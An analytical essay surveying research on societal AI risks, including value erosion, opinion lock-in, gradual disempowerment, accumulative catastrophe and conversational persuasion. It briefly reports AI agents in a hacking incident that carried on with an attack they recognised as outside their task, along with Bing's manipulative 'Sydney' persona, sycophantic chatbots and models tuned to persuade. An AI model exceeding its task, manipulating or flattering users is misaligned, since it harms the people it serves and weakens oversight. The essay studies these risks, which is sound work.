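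Suppose that two groups of countries have economies of the same size. One group insists that a human being review every decision to dismiss a worker or refuse a loan. The other lets software decide, and grows 5% a year faster as a result. After *t* years, the first group's share of the total is

1 / (1 + 1.05*ᵗ*).

The share begins at a half, falls to about 8% after 50 years, and is below 1% after 100, even though nobody in the first group has changed their mind. If that group's economy grew by 2% a year, it would grow sevenfold over the century. Its members would still hold the value, but they would have less and less say over trade rules, technical standards and wars. It is more likely that they would give up the value long before the century was over.

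A 5% gap is very large to sustain for so long. With a 1% gap, the group that keeps the value still has about 38% after 50 years and 27% after 100. The gap can also favor the group that keeps the value. Honesty and keeping contracts usually make a society richer, because people who trust each other spend less on guards and lawyers, so competition rewards values like these. The worry applies to values that are a competitive disadvantage, or that AI turns from an advantage into a disadvantage.

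*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) compares the erosion of values to an experiment on strands of RNA, the molecule that carries some viruses' genes. The biologist Sol Spiegelman kept the strands in a solution that supplied everything they needed for copying. Shorter strands copied faster, and the winners, known as Spiegelman's monster, had lost most of what made them a working virus. Sotala fears that as technology removes the constraints on human life, people who discard traits they no longer need will outcompete the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which Dafoe cites, had already taken this idea to its limit. Bostrom imagined a flourishing economy with nobody left to enjoy it, because digital minds that spent time on play, art or friendship had lost the competition for resources to those that only worked.

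A common objection is that centuries of competition have left people freer and better off. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. He suggests that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more valuable and knowledge economies needed educated, free workers. AI could end those conditions by replacing human labour. His reply shows that the good trend depended on conditions that may not last, but not that it will reverse.

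A rule can stop the decline in the example if it removes the advantage of dropping the value. A ban on unreviewed decisions would do this if it bound both groups, as would a penalty that removed the faster group's entire extra 5% of growth. If the penalty removed only four of the five points, a 1% gap would remain and the decline would continue more slowly. Within one country, ordinary legislation can impose such a rule. Between rival powers, Dafoe argues, the parties have to agree on what is unacceptable, find a way to observe compliance, and create incentives strong enough to secure it. Inspection is difficult because a government that reveals enough to reassure its rivals may also reveal its weaknesses. He suggests that neutral bodies could help, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material.

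Bostrom thought controlling this kind of evolution would take a world order capable of acting as a single agent. Dafoe warns that political remedies on that scale risk global totalitarianism, which could lock in bad values more firmly than competition would. He also thinks that because erosion is slow, governments have time to notice it and coordinate, but may never feel enough urgency to do so.

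### Advice that distorts moral judgement

Dai is concerned with failures of judgement itself, whereas competition can erode values even while everyone's judgement remains sound. Machine-learning systems work well on inputs similar to those they learned from but can fail badly on others. For example, an image classifier that reliably recognises pandas may label one a gibbon after someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to see. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses, since people also acquired their values in a narrow range of situations.

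He gives the example of a player who discovers that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first would help, and whether it matters that an identical copy is running elsewhere. Instincts formed in families and villages are little help with these questions, and a wrong answer might mean killing the creatures or wasting resources on them for ever.

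An AI system that sincerely tries to help could still do damage. It might give people power faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or invent pleasures far more absorbing than social media. While searching for whatever a user likes most, it could find something that wins approval by exploiting a flaw in the user's judgement. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

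Flattery is a simpler version of the same problem. If both sides of a quarrel consult a sycophantic chatbot, it will tell at least one of them something false whenever their claims conflict. It will not suggest that either of them apologise, though a friend might. Researchers have begun to test the effect in short experiments.

Deliberate manipulation would be worse, and Dai thinks attackers have the advantage. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the belief, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference precisely enough for a machine to learn it. The least reflective people are the easiest to protect, because they are certain of their values and can tell their AI systems to block every challenge. People who think they might be mistaken would give up the chance to learn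 if they did the same.

Critics have replied that people can reason carefully as well as react on instinct, and that careful reasoning has helped them cope with circumstances very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but says they often err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want. He suggests Nazism and cults as cases where this check failed even though the persuaders were only human. These cases show that many people can be led astray, but most societies have resisted most cults, and it is unclear how much more persuasive a machine could be.

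In later comments in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that a defence against AI persuasion may need decades of philosophical work and perhaps a long pause in AI development. A speaker in *Dialogue*, a debate about whether AI systems can discover goodness, is far more hopeful. He argues that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models grasped what it means to be good, whereas earlier ones only mirrored human values. If he is right, a good AI adviser could improve people's moral judgement. But it would have to be willing to displease them, and companies that train models on users' approval have a reason to avoid displeasing users.

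### Opinions that circulate between people and models

Language models are trained on human writing, and people increasingly learn from the models. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) gives an example. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began showing some users a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Journalists and users published the conversations, which became training material for later models, and researchers found it easy to prompt other companies' models to behave similarly.

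In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a loop would lead a whole population to become confident in a false belief. They use "lock-in" to mean that any belief, including a factual one, becomes entrenched. In their model, users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes imprecise measurements and reports a belief to a single AI system, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. The users combine the broadcast with their own measurements and report again. They mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, when it is partly based on their own earlier reports.

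Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, *λ*₁ the weight that the system gives to each user's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight that each user gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The population settles on a wrong answer if

(*N* − 1) *λ*₁ *λ*₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1. If the users double their trust to 0.2, the product becomes 2, and old evidence doubles in weight each time it goes round the loop. After ten loops, it counts 1,024 times. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and can never outweigh it, so random errors in the earliest measurements determine the outcome. In the simulations, the group reached the truth when the product was 0.9 and a false answer in every run when it was 1.1.

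Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, because 100 users need only a little trust to meet it. They acknowledge, though, that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the system divides its attention equally among users, so that *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out and the condition becomes *λ*₂ > 1. The population then goes wrong only if people trust the system more than themselves, which many may do more readily on tax law than on religion. The error may also be small, since the mistakes of many independent users partly cancel out. Fact-checking, and anything that AI systems discover without learning it from people, would pull beliefs back towards the truth. The model also assumes that there is a truth to find, so it describes factual beliefs better than values.

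The team then replaced the numbers with opinions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, simulated 100 people with views taken from a debating forum on Reddit, on topics such as whether population decline will benefit the young. It also simulated an authority that summarized everyone's views for the group to consider. On all four topics, opinions bunched together near one end of the scale. In the run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group's average began near the middle and ended at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple averaging would have left it near the middle, so something else pushed it to an extreme, possibly a quirk of the model, which simulated every participant. The agents also followed instructions about how far to trust the authority and never encountered new evidence.

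Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. This variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team also looked for abrupt changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

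Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The messages record what people asked a chatbot about, which is a poor guide to what they believe. If a new version is better at one kind of task, users may use it more for that task and take their other questions elsewhere. The data are consistent with a loop that narrows opinion, but they don't establish that anyone's opinions changed, let alone irreversibly. Experiments on whether AI makes people's writing more alike test a smaller part of the same idea.

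### Norms that people stop practising

People learn to apologise, bargain and hear out an opponent mostly by doing so with others who do the same. Sahoo argues that AI companions, therapists, mentors and debating partners could replace these human partners, and calls this "participation displacement". People would then form and defend their values with machines, and human experience would have less influence on which values spread.

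Suppose two neighbours disagree about who should pay for a fence and let their AI agents settle it. The agents may agree on a fair price within seconds. But neither neighbour has seen the other give way, so neither has any new reason to think the other is reasonable. Both will probably use agents again next time, and each becomes less sure that the other would compromise.

AI could make it cheap to delegate nearly all everyday bargaining, and no one knows how much practice a norm such as compromise needs to survive. Compromise has survived centuries of lawyers and estate agents negotiating for other people, but their clients still did most of their everyday bargaining themselves. Some delegation may help, since a shy person can rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then have it. Delegation might also make dishonesty easier by letting people profit from lies told on their behalf,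 and experiments can at least test this.

Sahoo also builds on the theory of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their economies, governments and culture without any sudden takeover. Sahoo thinks culture is the most important of the three because it forms the values by which people govern the other two. In this account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation of the economy, and weak regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts the culture further. Unlike unemployment, the loss would be hard to notice, because people whose values have shifted experience the new values simply as what they want.

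A lost job can also change what someone values, and the paper doesn't show that culture usually changes first. As evidence that the spiral has begun, Sahoo says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but supports this with two works published in 2014, before most of the events people usually have in mind. Qiu and colleagues, surveying research on whether such algorithms trap people in echo chambers, report conflicting findings and no settled conclusion. The paper also claims that the loss conceals itself, but nothing could count against the theory if complaints show that a culture is in trouble and silence shows that it is in worse trouble.

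Sahoo tries to avoid this problem with measurements that don't depend on what people say they want. One is the share of social time that people spend with other people. Someone who spends three hours a day with friends and one with a chatbot would score 0.75. Others measure how much popular culture humans produce, how much of its selection they control, and how varied AI-made culture is compared with human-made culture. These figures could show that machines had taken over an activity, but not whether any value had been lost. Citizens' assemblies would set the limits, and Sahoo concedes that an assembly might freely choose more AI than the index recommends. People would then have endorsed the change after deliberating, which is roughly the closest political equivalent to endorsement on reflection.

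### Fragmentation and uniformity

Some of these mechanisms would leave people with too little in common, and others would make them too alike. A fragmented society lacks common standards for settling disputes, while a uniform one has few dissenters to notice when a standard is wrong. The loop in Qiu and colleagues' model leads towards uniformity. Persuaders with competing aims, or chatbots that endorse each user's existing views, would tend to fragment a society.

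AI could make people within a group more alike while driving groups further apart. Imagine four towns of equal size, each split evenly among the same four opinions on an issue. Each town adopts a chatbot that learns from its residents, and over some years each settles on a different opinion. A survey of all four towns would still find that a quarter of people hold each opinion, but everyone would now agree with the rest of their own town and disagree with people from the other three.

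This makes the problem hard to remedy. Qiu and colleagues argue that tailoring models to individuals only shrinks the echo chamber from everyone to one person, who can still mistake a model's repetition of their views for confirmation. Giving everyone the same model would preserve common ground but also strengthen the pull towards one opinion. Sahoo proposes letting communities set different rules for the AI systems they use, and requiring large majorities for rules that bind everybody. That could keep the four towns distinct from one another, but each would still need people who disagree with their neighbours.

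## The argument for ranking these risks with accidents, and the objections

AI could plausibly divide a society, weaken its members' bargaining power or wear away their common standards. That alone doesn't make these dangers as worrying as technical accidents, since a plausible danger may turn out to be small, brief or impossible to prevent. The argument for equal concern needs four premises:

1. Harm to a society's stability or values could be as severe as the harm from a major accident.
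2. It is not much less likely.
3. It could last.
4. Effort now could reduce it.

All four have to hold for the same harm. A decade of rising distrust is fairly likely, but people could probably recover from it. A permanent loss of human control over government would be as bad as almost any accident, but it is much harder to show that it is likely. Combining the likelihood of the first with the severity of the second doesn't show that any single danger deserves equal concern. People who worry about accidents can make the same mistake by combining the likelihood of small accidents, such as the cases where AI agents have deleted databases, with the severity of one that ends civilisation, which has never happened.

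### Three incomplete cases

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists, the AI governance researcher Garfinkel made an early comparison of these risks. He took the viewpoint of people who give great weight to future generations, asked whether instability, lock-in or accidents could permanently change the world, and found gaps in the case for each.

People who worried about instability mainly feared war. Countries would compete for AI's economic and military benefits, and some would overtake others, which many scholars of international security think makes conflict especially likely. New weapons might favour attack or make accidental escalation easier, and governments might misread how their rivals were using an unfamiliar technology. Unemployment and inequality could also damage institutions at home. Garfinkel found much of this plausible and important,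 but there was so little research that nobody could say how worried to be, or even whether AI would be destabilising.

On lock-in, he pointed out that few human arrangements other than the major religions have lasted many centuries, and that people could seldom have predicted which ones would be worth keeping. He doubted that anyone would soon make truly irreversible decisions about AI.

The case for catastrophic accidents rested mostly on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their standard story, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and takes over the world's resources to pursue it. Garfinkel objected that developers usually shape a system's behaviour with feedback while it gradually becomes more capable. Machine learning had also produced behaviour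 that no one could specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so he didn't see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

In 2018, the published arguments for ranking accidents as a risk were not clearly better than those for instability. Since then, researchers have been able to study misbehaviour in real systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but carried on, and one of them noted that its peers were doing it. This doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but it provides an observation where part of the argument had relied on a thought experiment. By contrast, the case for societal risk has developed mainly through more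 detailed theory.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to show that societal harm could be both severe and permanent. It starts from the fact that somebody in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want wages, and the customer can pay because somebody wants the customer's work. The economy serves people fairly well because people do most of the work and most of the buying. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share had stayed around 60% for over a century.

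Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture and the state also serve people largely because both depend on people. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence them without trying, because a government with no taxpayers, officials or soldiers would fall. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no one has lived in a society without it. If machines take over the work people do, both kinds weaken, even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

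Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Wages might rise for a while, as people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. Owning shares may not protect people for long. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

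In the past, a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community, which was a crude safeguard against harmful beliefs. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, such a belief could keep spreading after ruining the people who held it. Automating the police and army would also make revolt less of a threat to governments, and laws drafted by AI could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI's help.

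One response is that institutions can correct each other. For example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the state, which would gain leverage over citizens who once supported it with their taxes but now depended on it for their living. Letting the state police AI-made culture would give it control over what its critics can say, and giving voters more direct power would expose the state to anyone who could manipulate the voters. Money can also buy influence in both politics and culture, as when the tobacco industry spent decades shaping laws and attitudes to smoking.

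Governments later restricted tobacco advertising, and smoking fell in many countries. Institutions can correct one another even when a rich industry resists. But those governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and the theory is about what happens when governments no longer need them.

This is also the reason to think the loss could be permanent. Regimes have starved and murdered their subjects before, but they still relied on people, and those that failed to meet basic needs tended to collapse. A regime whose machines grow the food and staff the army would not have that weakness. The argument is strongest if machines replace nearly everyone the regime relies on. A government that still needed a few thousand engineers to run its data centres would have to keep them content, though it could neglect everyone else.

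### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt disaster caused by an extremely capable system, as in the paperclip thought experiment. The accumulative route is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society, until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route to climate change, where no single emission does much harm.

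Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged material has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate in the recovery. Riots follow, countries focus on their own emergencies, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

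Unlike the gradual decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this scenario ends in a sudden collapse. It also includes misuse and accidents, because a deliberate attack triggers the collapse and failing AI systems in hospitals and communications make the damage worse. The accumulative route therefore overlaps with accident risk, and part of the claim is that one society can survive an accident that would destroy another.

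Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should give "equal attention" to how social risks compound, because otherwise they would miss dangers that build up gradually. That is a good reason to give the subject some attention, but justifying equal attention would require some idea of how likely such a gradual build-up is, and a scenario can't provide that.

She also considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most countries resumed ordinary life within a few years and their connections also let them share vaccines.

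### People who fight back

Both scenarios largely leave out how people would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also have feedback that counteracts change, much as a thermostat switches the heating off when the temperature rises. People who see their livelihoods threatened form unions, elect different politicians, sabotage machines or go on strike, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would decline at the same time. The European Union has stronger job protection than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so the same technology should have different effects in each.

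The criticism is partly fair. Kasirzadeh does include riots and wars, and her diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries, but in her story conflict only deepens the crisis. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that automated policing could break up protests early. A region that held out might also fall behind because, as discussed earlier, some values are a disadvantage in competition. These are reasons why resistance could fail, but we should also be able to tell from a worked-out mechanism when it would fail.

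*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supplies some of the missing detail by describing gradual loss of control as a chain of events. More capable AI is used more widely, which pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford to live. Laying out the steps shows where the chain could be broken. Unemployment benefits, for example, can keep people who lose their jobs from going hungry. The paper accordingly places much of the risk management late in the chain, in controlling how AI enters society and in meeting people's needs. But listing the steps doesn't show how probable they are.

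Jedlička expects more conflict than in the gradual scenarios, possibly between a bloc whose income depends on AI and a movement of people who have lost work or independence to it. The conflict could even start before the technology arrives. For example, a union convinced that AI will eliminate its members' jobs within two years might call a national strike, which would do damage even if the forecast were wrong. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity", in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough changes society enough to redirect or even prevent the technology.

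If he is right, a quiet, permanent slide is less likely and open instability more likely, so his criticism weakens the third premise and strengthens the second. He acknowledges that he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a systematic method for building scenarios, so much the same complaint applies to his own alternative.

### Severe but temporary harm

One objection is that the harm from conflict may not last. Garfinkel pointed out in 2018 that even a war of medium size by historical standards might make little difference to the distant future, though he admitted that this was a rather callous way to look at it. Affecting the distant future is a very demanding standard, and almost every accident on record would fail it too. People who care mainly about those alive now have no reason to treat a war that kills a million people as less serious than an accident that kills a million. The objection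 therefore applies only to a ranking of existential risks.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and insist that evidence for severe disruption isn't evidence for any of the three. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how a hazard causes real damage, how the damage spreads, why attempts to stop it fail, how it reaches the scale of a civilisation, why recovery fails and why the result is permanent.

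Suppose each of those six steps has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened. The whole sequence then has about a 1.6% chance, which rises to 26% if each step has an 80% chance. Someone who calls every step "plausible" could mean either 50% or 80%, even though the totals differ by a factor of about seventeen.

Disempowerment can happen in fewer steps because it needs no disaster. AI systems take over important decisions, and people lose real influence and eventually can't realistically get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as existential only if the loss is permanent. A council that lets software decide planning applications hasn't lost control if it can overrule the software or replace it next year. By this test, evidence about whether people can still reverse a decision to delegate matters more than evidence about how much they have delegated.

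The same requirement applies to accidents, because a rogue AI system would also have to cause damage, spread it, defeat attempts at containment and prevent recovery. Separating the steps lowers confidence in both kinds of forecast, but doesn't by itself rank one risk above the other.

### AI as a normal technology

A broader objection is that societies will adapt to AI, as they did to electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society over decades, at a speed limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Electric motors gave factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.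 In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes. After the flash crash of 2010, new rules introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel similarly said that gradual change gives institutions time to prepare and tends to produce small failures before large ones. He added that this isn't always enough, since governments have seen climate change coming and still not dealt with it properly.

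Researchers disagree about how fast AI will spread. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that adoption will be slow, and expects a profound jump in capabilities. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still thinks his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

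Slow adoption of AI wouldn't refute the theory of gradual disempowerment, which doesn't assume a sudden jump. The disagreement is about why societies adapted well to earlier technologies. If the reason is that voters, courts and regulators learn from failures, societies can adapt again. But if societies adapted because factories and armies still needed people, the record with electricity is a poor guide to AI, which could remove that need.

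The normal-technology view also doesn't favour accidents over societal harm. On this view, catastrophe through a rogue system is also less likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's disadvantages to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. Someone who accepts their view might worry less about AI overall but give social harms a larger share of the remaining worry. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes institutions as an important source of stability but in need of serious reform. It treats alignment as one defence among several and calls resilience the most neglected.

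### Instability as a risk factor

Temporary instability could still have permanent effects if it made a catastrophic accident more likely. A government facing riots might skip safety tests to get a new system into service. A regulator might lose its budget, or hostile countries might stop warning each other about dangerous failures. This is the risk-factor argument, and it answers Garfinkel's point about medium-sized wars, because a war could make such an accident more likely even if the war's direct effects didn't last.

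Suppose that a catastrophic accident has a 5% chance in a stable society and a 10% chance in an unstable one, and that the chance of instability is 30%. The total risk is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%.

Preventing instability would lower the total by 1.5 percentage points, to 5%. Making every AI system safe enough to cut accident risk by a fifth in both kinds of society would lower it by 1.3 points. On these numbers, preventing instability would reduce the risk slightly more than a substantial advance in engineering would.

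The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the reductions in risk in percentage points and includes a more modest policy that cuts the chance of instability by a fifth.

| Assumptions | Total risk | Prevent all instability | Cut the chance of instability by a fifth | Cut accident risk by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.5% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Instability raises accident risk only to 6% | 5.3% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
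| Instability raises accident risk to 15% | 8.0% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance of instability is 10% | 5.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Chance of instability is 50% | 7.5% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The original comparison was generous to stability, because it set the complete prevention of instability against a partial improvement in safety. No government can guarantee the former. When both policies achieve a cut of a fifth, safer AI does better in every row. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If *a* is the accident risk in a stable society, *b* the risk in an unstable one and *q* the chance of instability, the total is

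*a* + *q*(*b* − *a*).

If instability harms people only by causing accidents, work on instability can prevent only those accidents, while work on accidents also prevents accidents with other causes. Cutting the risk of all accidents by a given proportion will therefore always prevent more harm than cutting the risk from instability by the same proportion.

Two things could reverse this. One is that instability might lead directly to a permanent catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a dictatorship that no one can remove. With the original numbers, the two policies would be equally valuable if instability led to such a catastrophe about one time in six, which would add five percentage points to the total risk. That is a high rate, but people who take gradual disempowerment seriously might accept something near it.

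The effort needed to reduce each risk could also reverse the ranking. If cutting accident risk by a fifth took 10,000 researchers and cutting the chance of instability by a fifth took 1,000, each researcher would achieve more than twice as much by working on instability. But accident risk could just as easily be the easier one to reduce. Governments have tried to keep their countries stable for thousands of years, with mixed success, whereas engineers have worked on AI safety for a short time and may still find easy improvements.

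The calculation also assumes that instability causes the extra accidents. An arms race might make countries both unstable and careless, in which case calming domestic politics would do little to prevent accidents. Causation may also run the other way, since a major accident could destabilise a society. Preventing instability and cutting accident risk by a fifth would together save 2.5 points, less than the 2.8 obtained by adding their separate savings, because preventing instability removes less accident risk when that risk is already lower.

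### If alignment were solved

Making AI systems reliably do what people want might prevent accidents, but Großmann argues that it would not remove the societal risks. He claims that human values are too varied and changeable to define a single target for alignment, that no one can guarantee a system will meet even a well-defined target in every situation, and that meeting such a target wouldn't make society safe.

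AI can cause social harm even when it does its job correctly each time. Suppose that police record six burglaries in one district and four in another, although the true rates are the same. Software sends more patrols to the first district, where officers then record more crime, which leads the software to send still more patrols. Research that Großmann cites found that this loop can keep escalating even when police accurately record crime wherever they are. In another example, an AI assistant helps each user file a complaint with a public office, as they asked, and the office stops functioning because it was built for the number of complaints that people would write themselves.

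Groups of AI agents may also behave worse than their members. Großmann describes an experiment with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Aligning each agent better might therefore have prevented the problem.

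Whether solving alignment would remove the societal risks depends on what alignment means. If an aligned system is one that pursues the aims of its makers or users, solving alignment doesn't resolve conflicts between users. A thousand companies could each tell an obedient system to cut payroll, and together put millions of people out of work. If alignment means serving the interests of humanity as a whole, success would remove the societal risks more or less by definition, but engineers would first have to decide what those interests are, a question that politics has never settled. Großmann's claim that alignment can't be guaranteed also weakens the case for shifting attention away from accidents, because it implies that accident risk will never disappear. However, the proofs behind the claim concern the worst case, and he accepts that narrow alignment problems can be solved.

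A more hopeful reply is that well-aligned AI could help institutions cope. Kulveit and colleagues, although they think alignment alone is insufficient, suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors. With such a delegate, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer could contest an eviction as skilfully as the landlord's firm. They also suggest better forecasting and tools for collective bargaining, which rival companies could use to find terms on which all of them would slow down. A delegate that secretly pursued other aims would be worse than none, so these remedies need alignment, and work on accidents contributes to them too.

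But everyone else would have delegates too. If the landlord can buy a hundred times as much computing power, the tenant may be no better off than before. An aligned system also serves whoever controls it. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may find AI officials attractive because officials they can control won't challenge orders out of personal conviction. Such obedience would help an accountable government serve its citizens better, but it would also make a dictator more secure.

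### Whether effort now would help

The fourth premise is the easiest to take for granted. A change can be important without anyone being able to influence it. Garfinkel asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well. The changes ahead were enormous, but it is unclear what he could have done that would predictably improve the world today. Garfinkel still favoured work on AI safety and governance, partly because he knew of no cause with a high assurance of long-term impact, and partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on the long-term problems.

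Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Limits on AI would sacrifice some of its benefits, and the greater the loss, the harder companies and countries would try to evade them. They therefore regard such limits mostly as a way to gain time. Großmann wants to spend money now on making institutions more resilient rather than wait for a solution to alignment that may never come. Resilience helps against several dangers at once. For example, a power grid that engineers can restart by hand is useful after a cyberattack, a software fault or a storm. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which also favours resilience, acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

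Measurement may be the easiest place to begin, because it can start before anyone knows how to regulate. An Englishman in 1780 could have started counting the children who worked in the mills, even though he could not have designed a good factory law. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Like Sahoo, they also want to track how much of popular culture people still produce.

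## Short experiments on persuasion, moral judgement and uniformity

Researchers can test some links in these theories without waiting for a society to change. In a survey experiment, they recruit people to perform a set task, often once and for a few minutes, and randomly assign each person a version of it. Suppose that 1,000 people discuss immigration with a chatbot and another 1,000 discuss their hobbies with it. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be much alike in age, temperament and past votes. If they then give clearly different answers about immigration, the conversation caused the difference. Researchers can seldom establish such an effect from records of ordinary use, since people who choose to talk politics with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't.

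But the researchers also create the situation they study by paying people to take part, picking the topic and instructing the chatbot. A survey experiment can therefore show how a conversation affects the people who have it, but not how many people would have one if nobody paid them. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a pill lowers blood pressure, but not how many patients will remember to take it.

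### Changing political opinions

The theory that an elite could use AI to divide the public assumes that spending on persuasion works. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments that bear on this assumption, with about 77,000 responses from British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but on average they completed seven, in about nine minutes.

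In the average condition, the conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. To isolate the effect of size, the team used the same method to train open models of different sizes for conversation. Ten times as much computing power in the original training added about 1.8 points. Size made no reliable difference among commercial models, which companies finish training with their own secret methods. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the team would expect to gain by training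 a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest one they tested.

Training aimed at persuasion also made models more persuasive. The team built a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and always sent that reply. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A small campaign or a hostile government could afford to do the same. Cheap persuasion might therefore make it harder for a single entrenched elite to divide the public unopposed, while also giving many more people the means to try.

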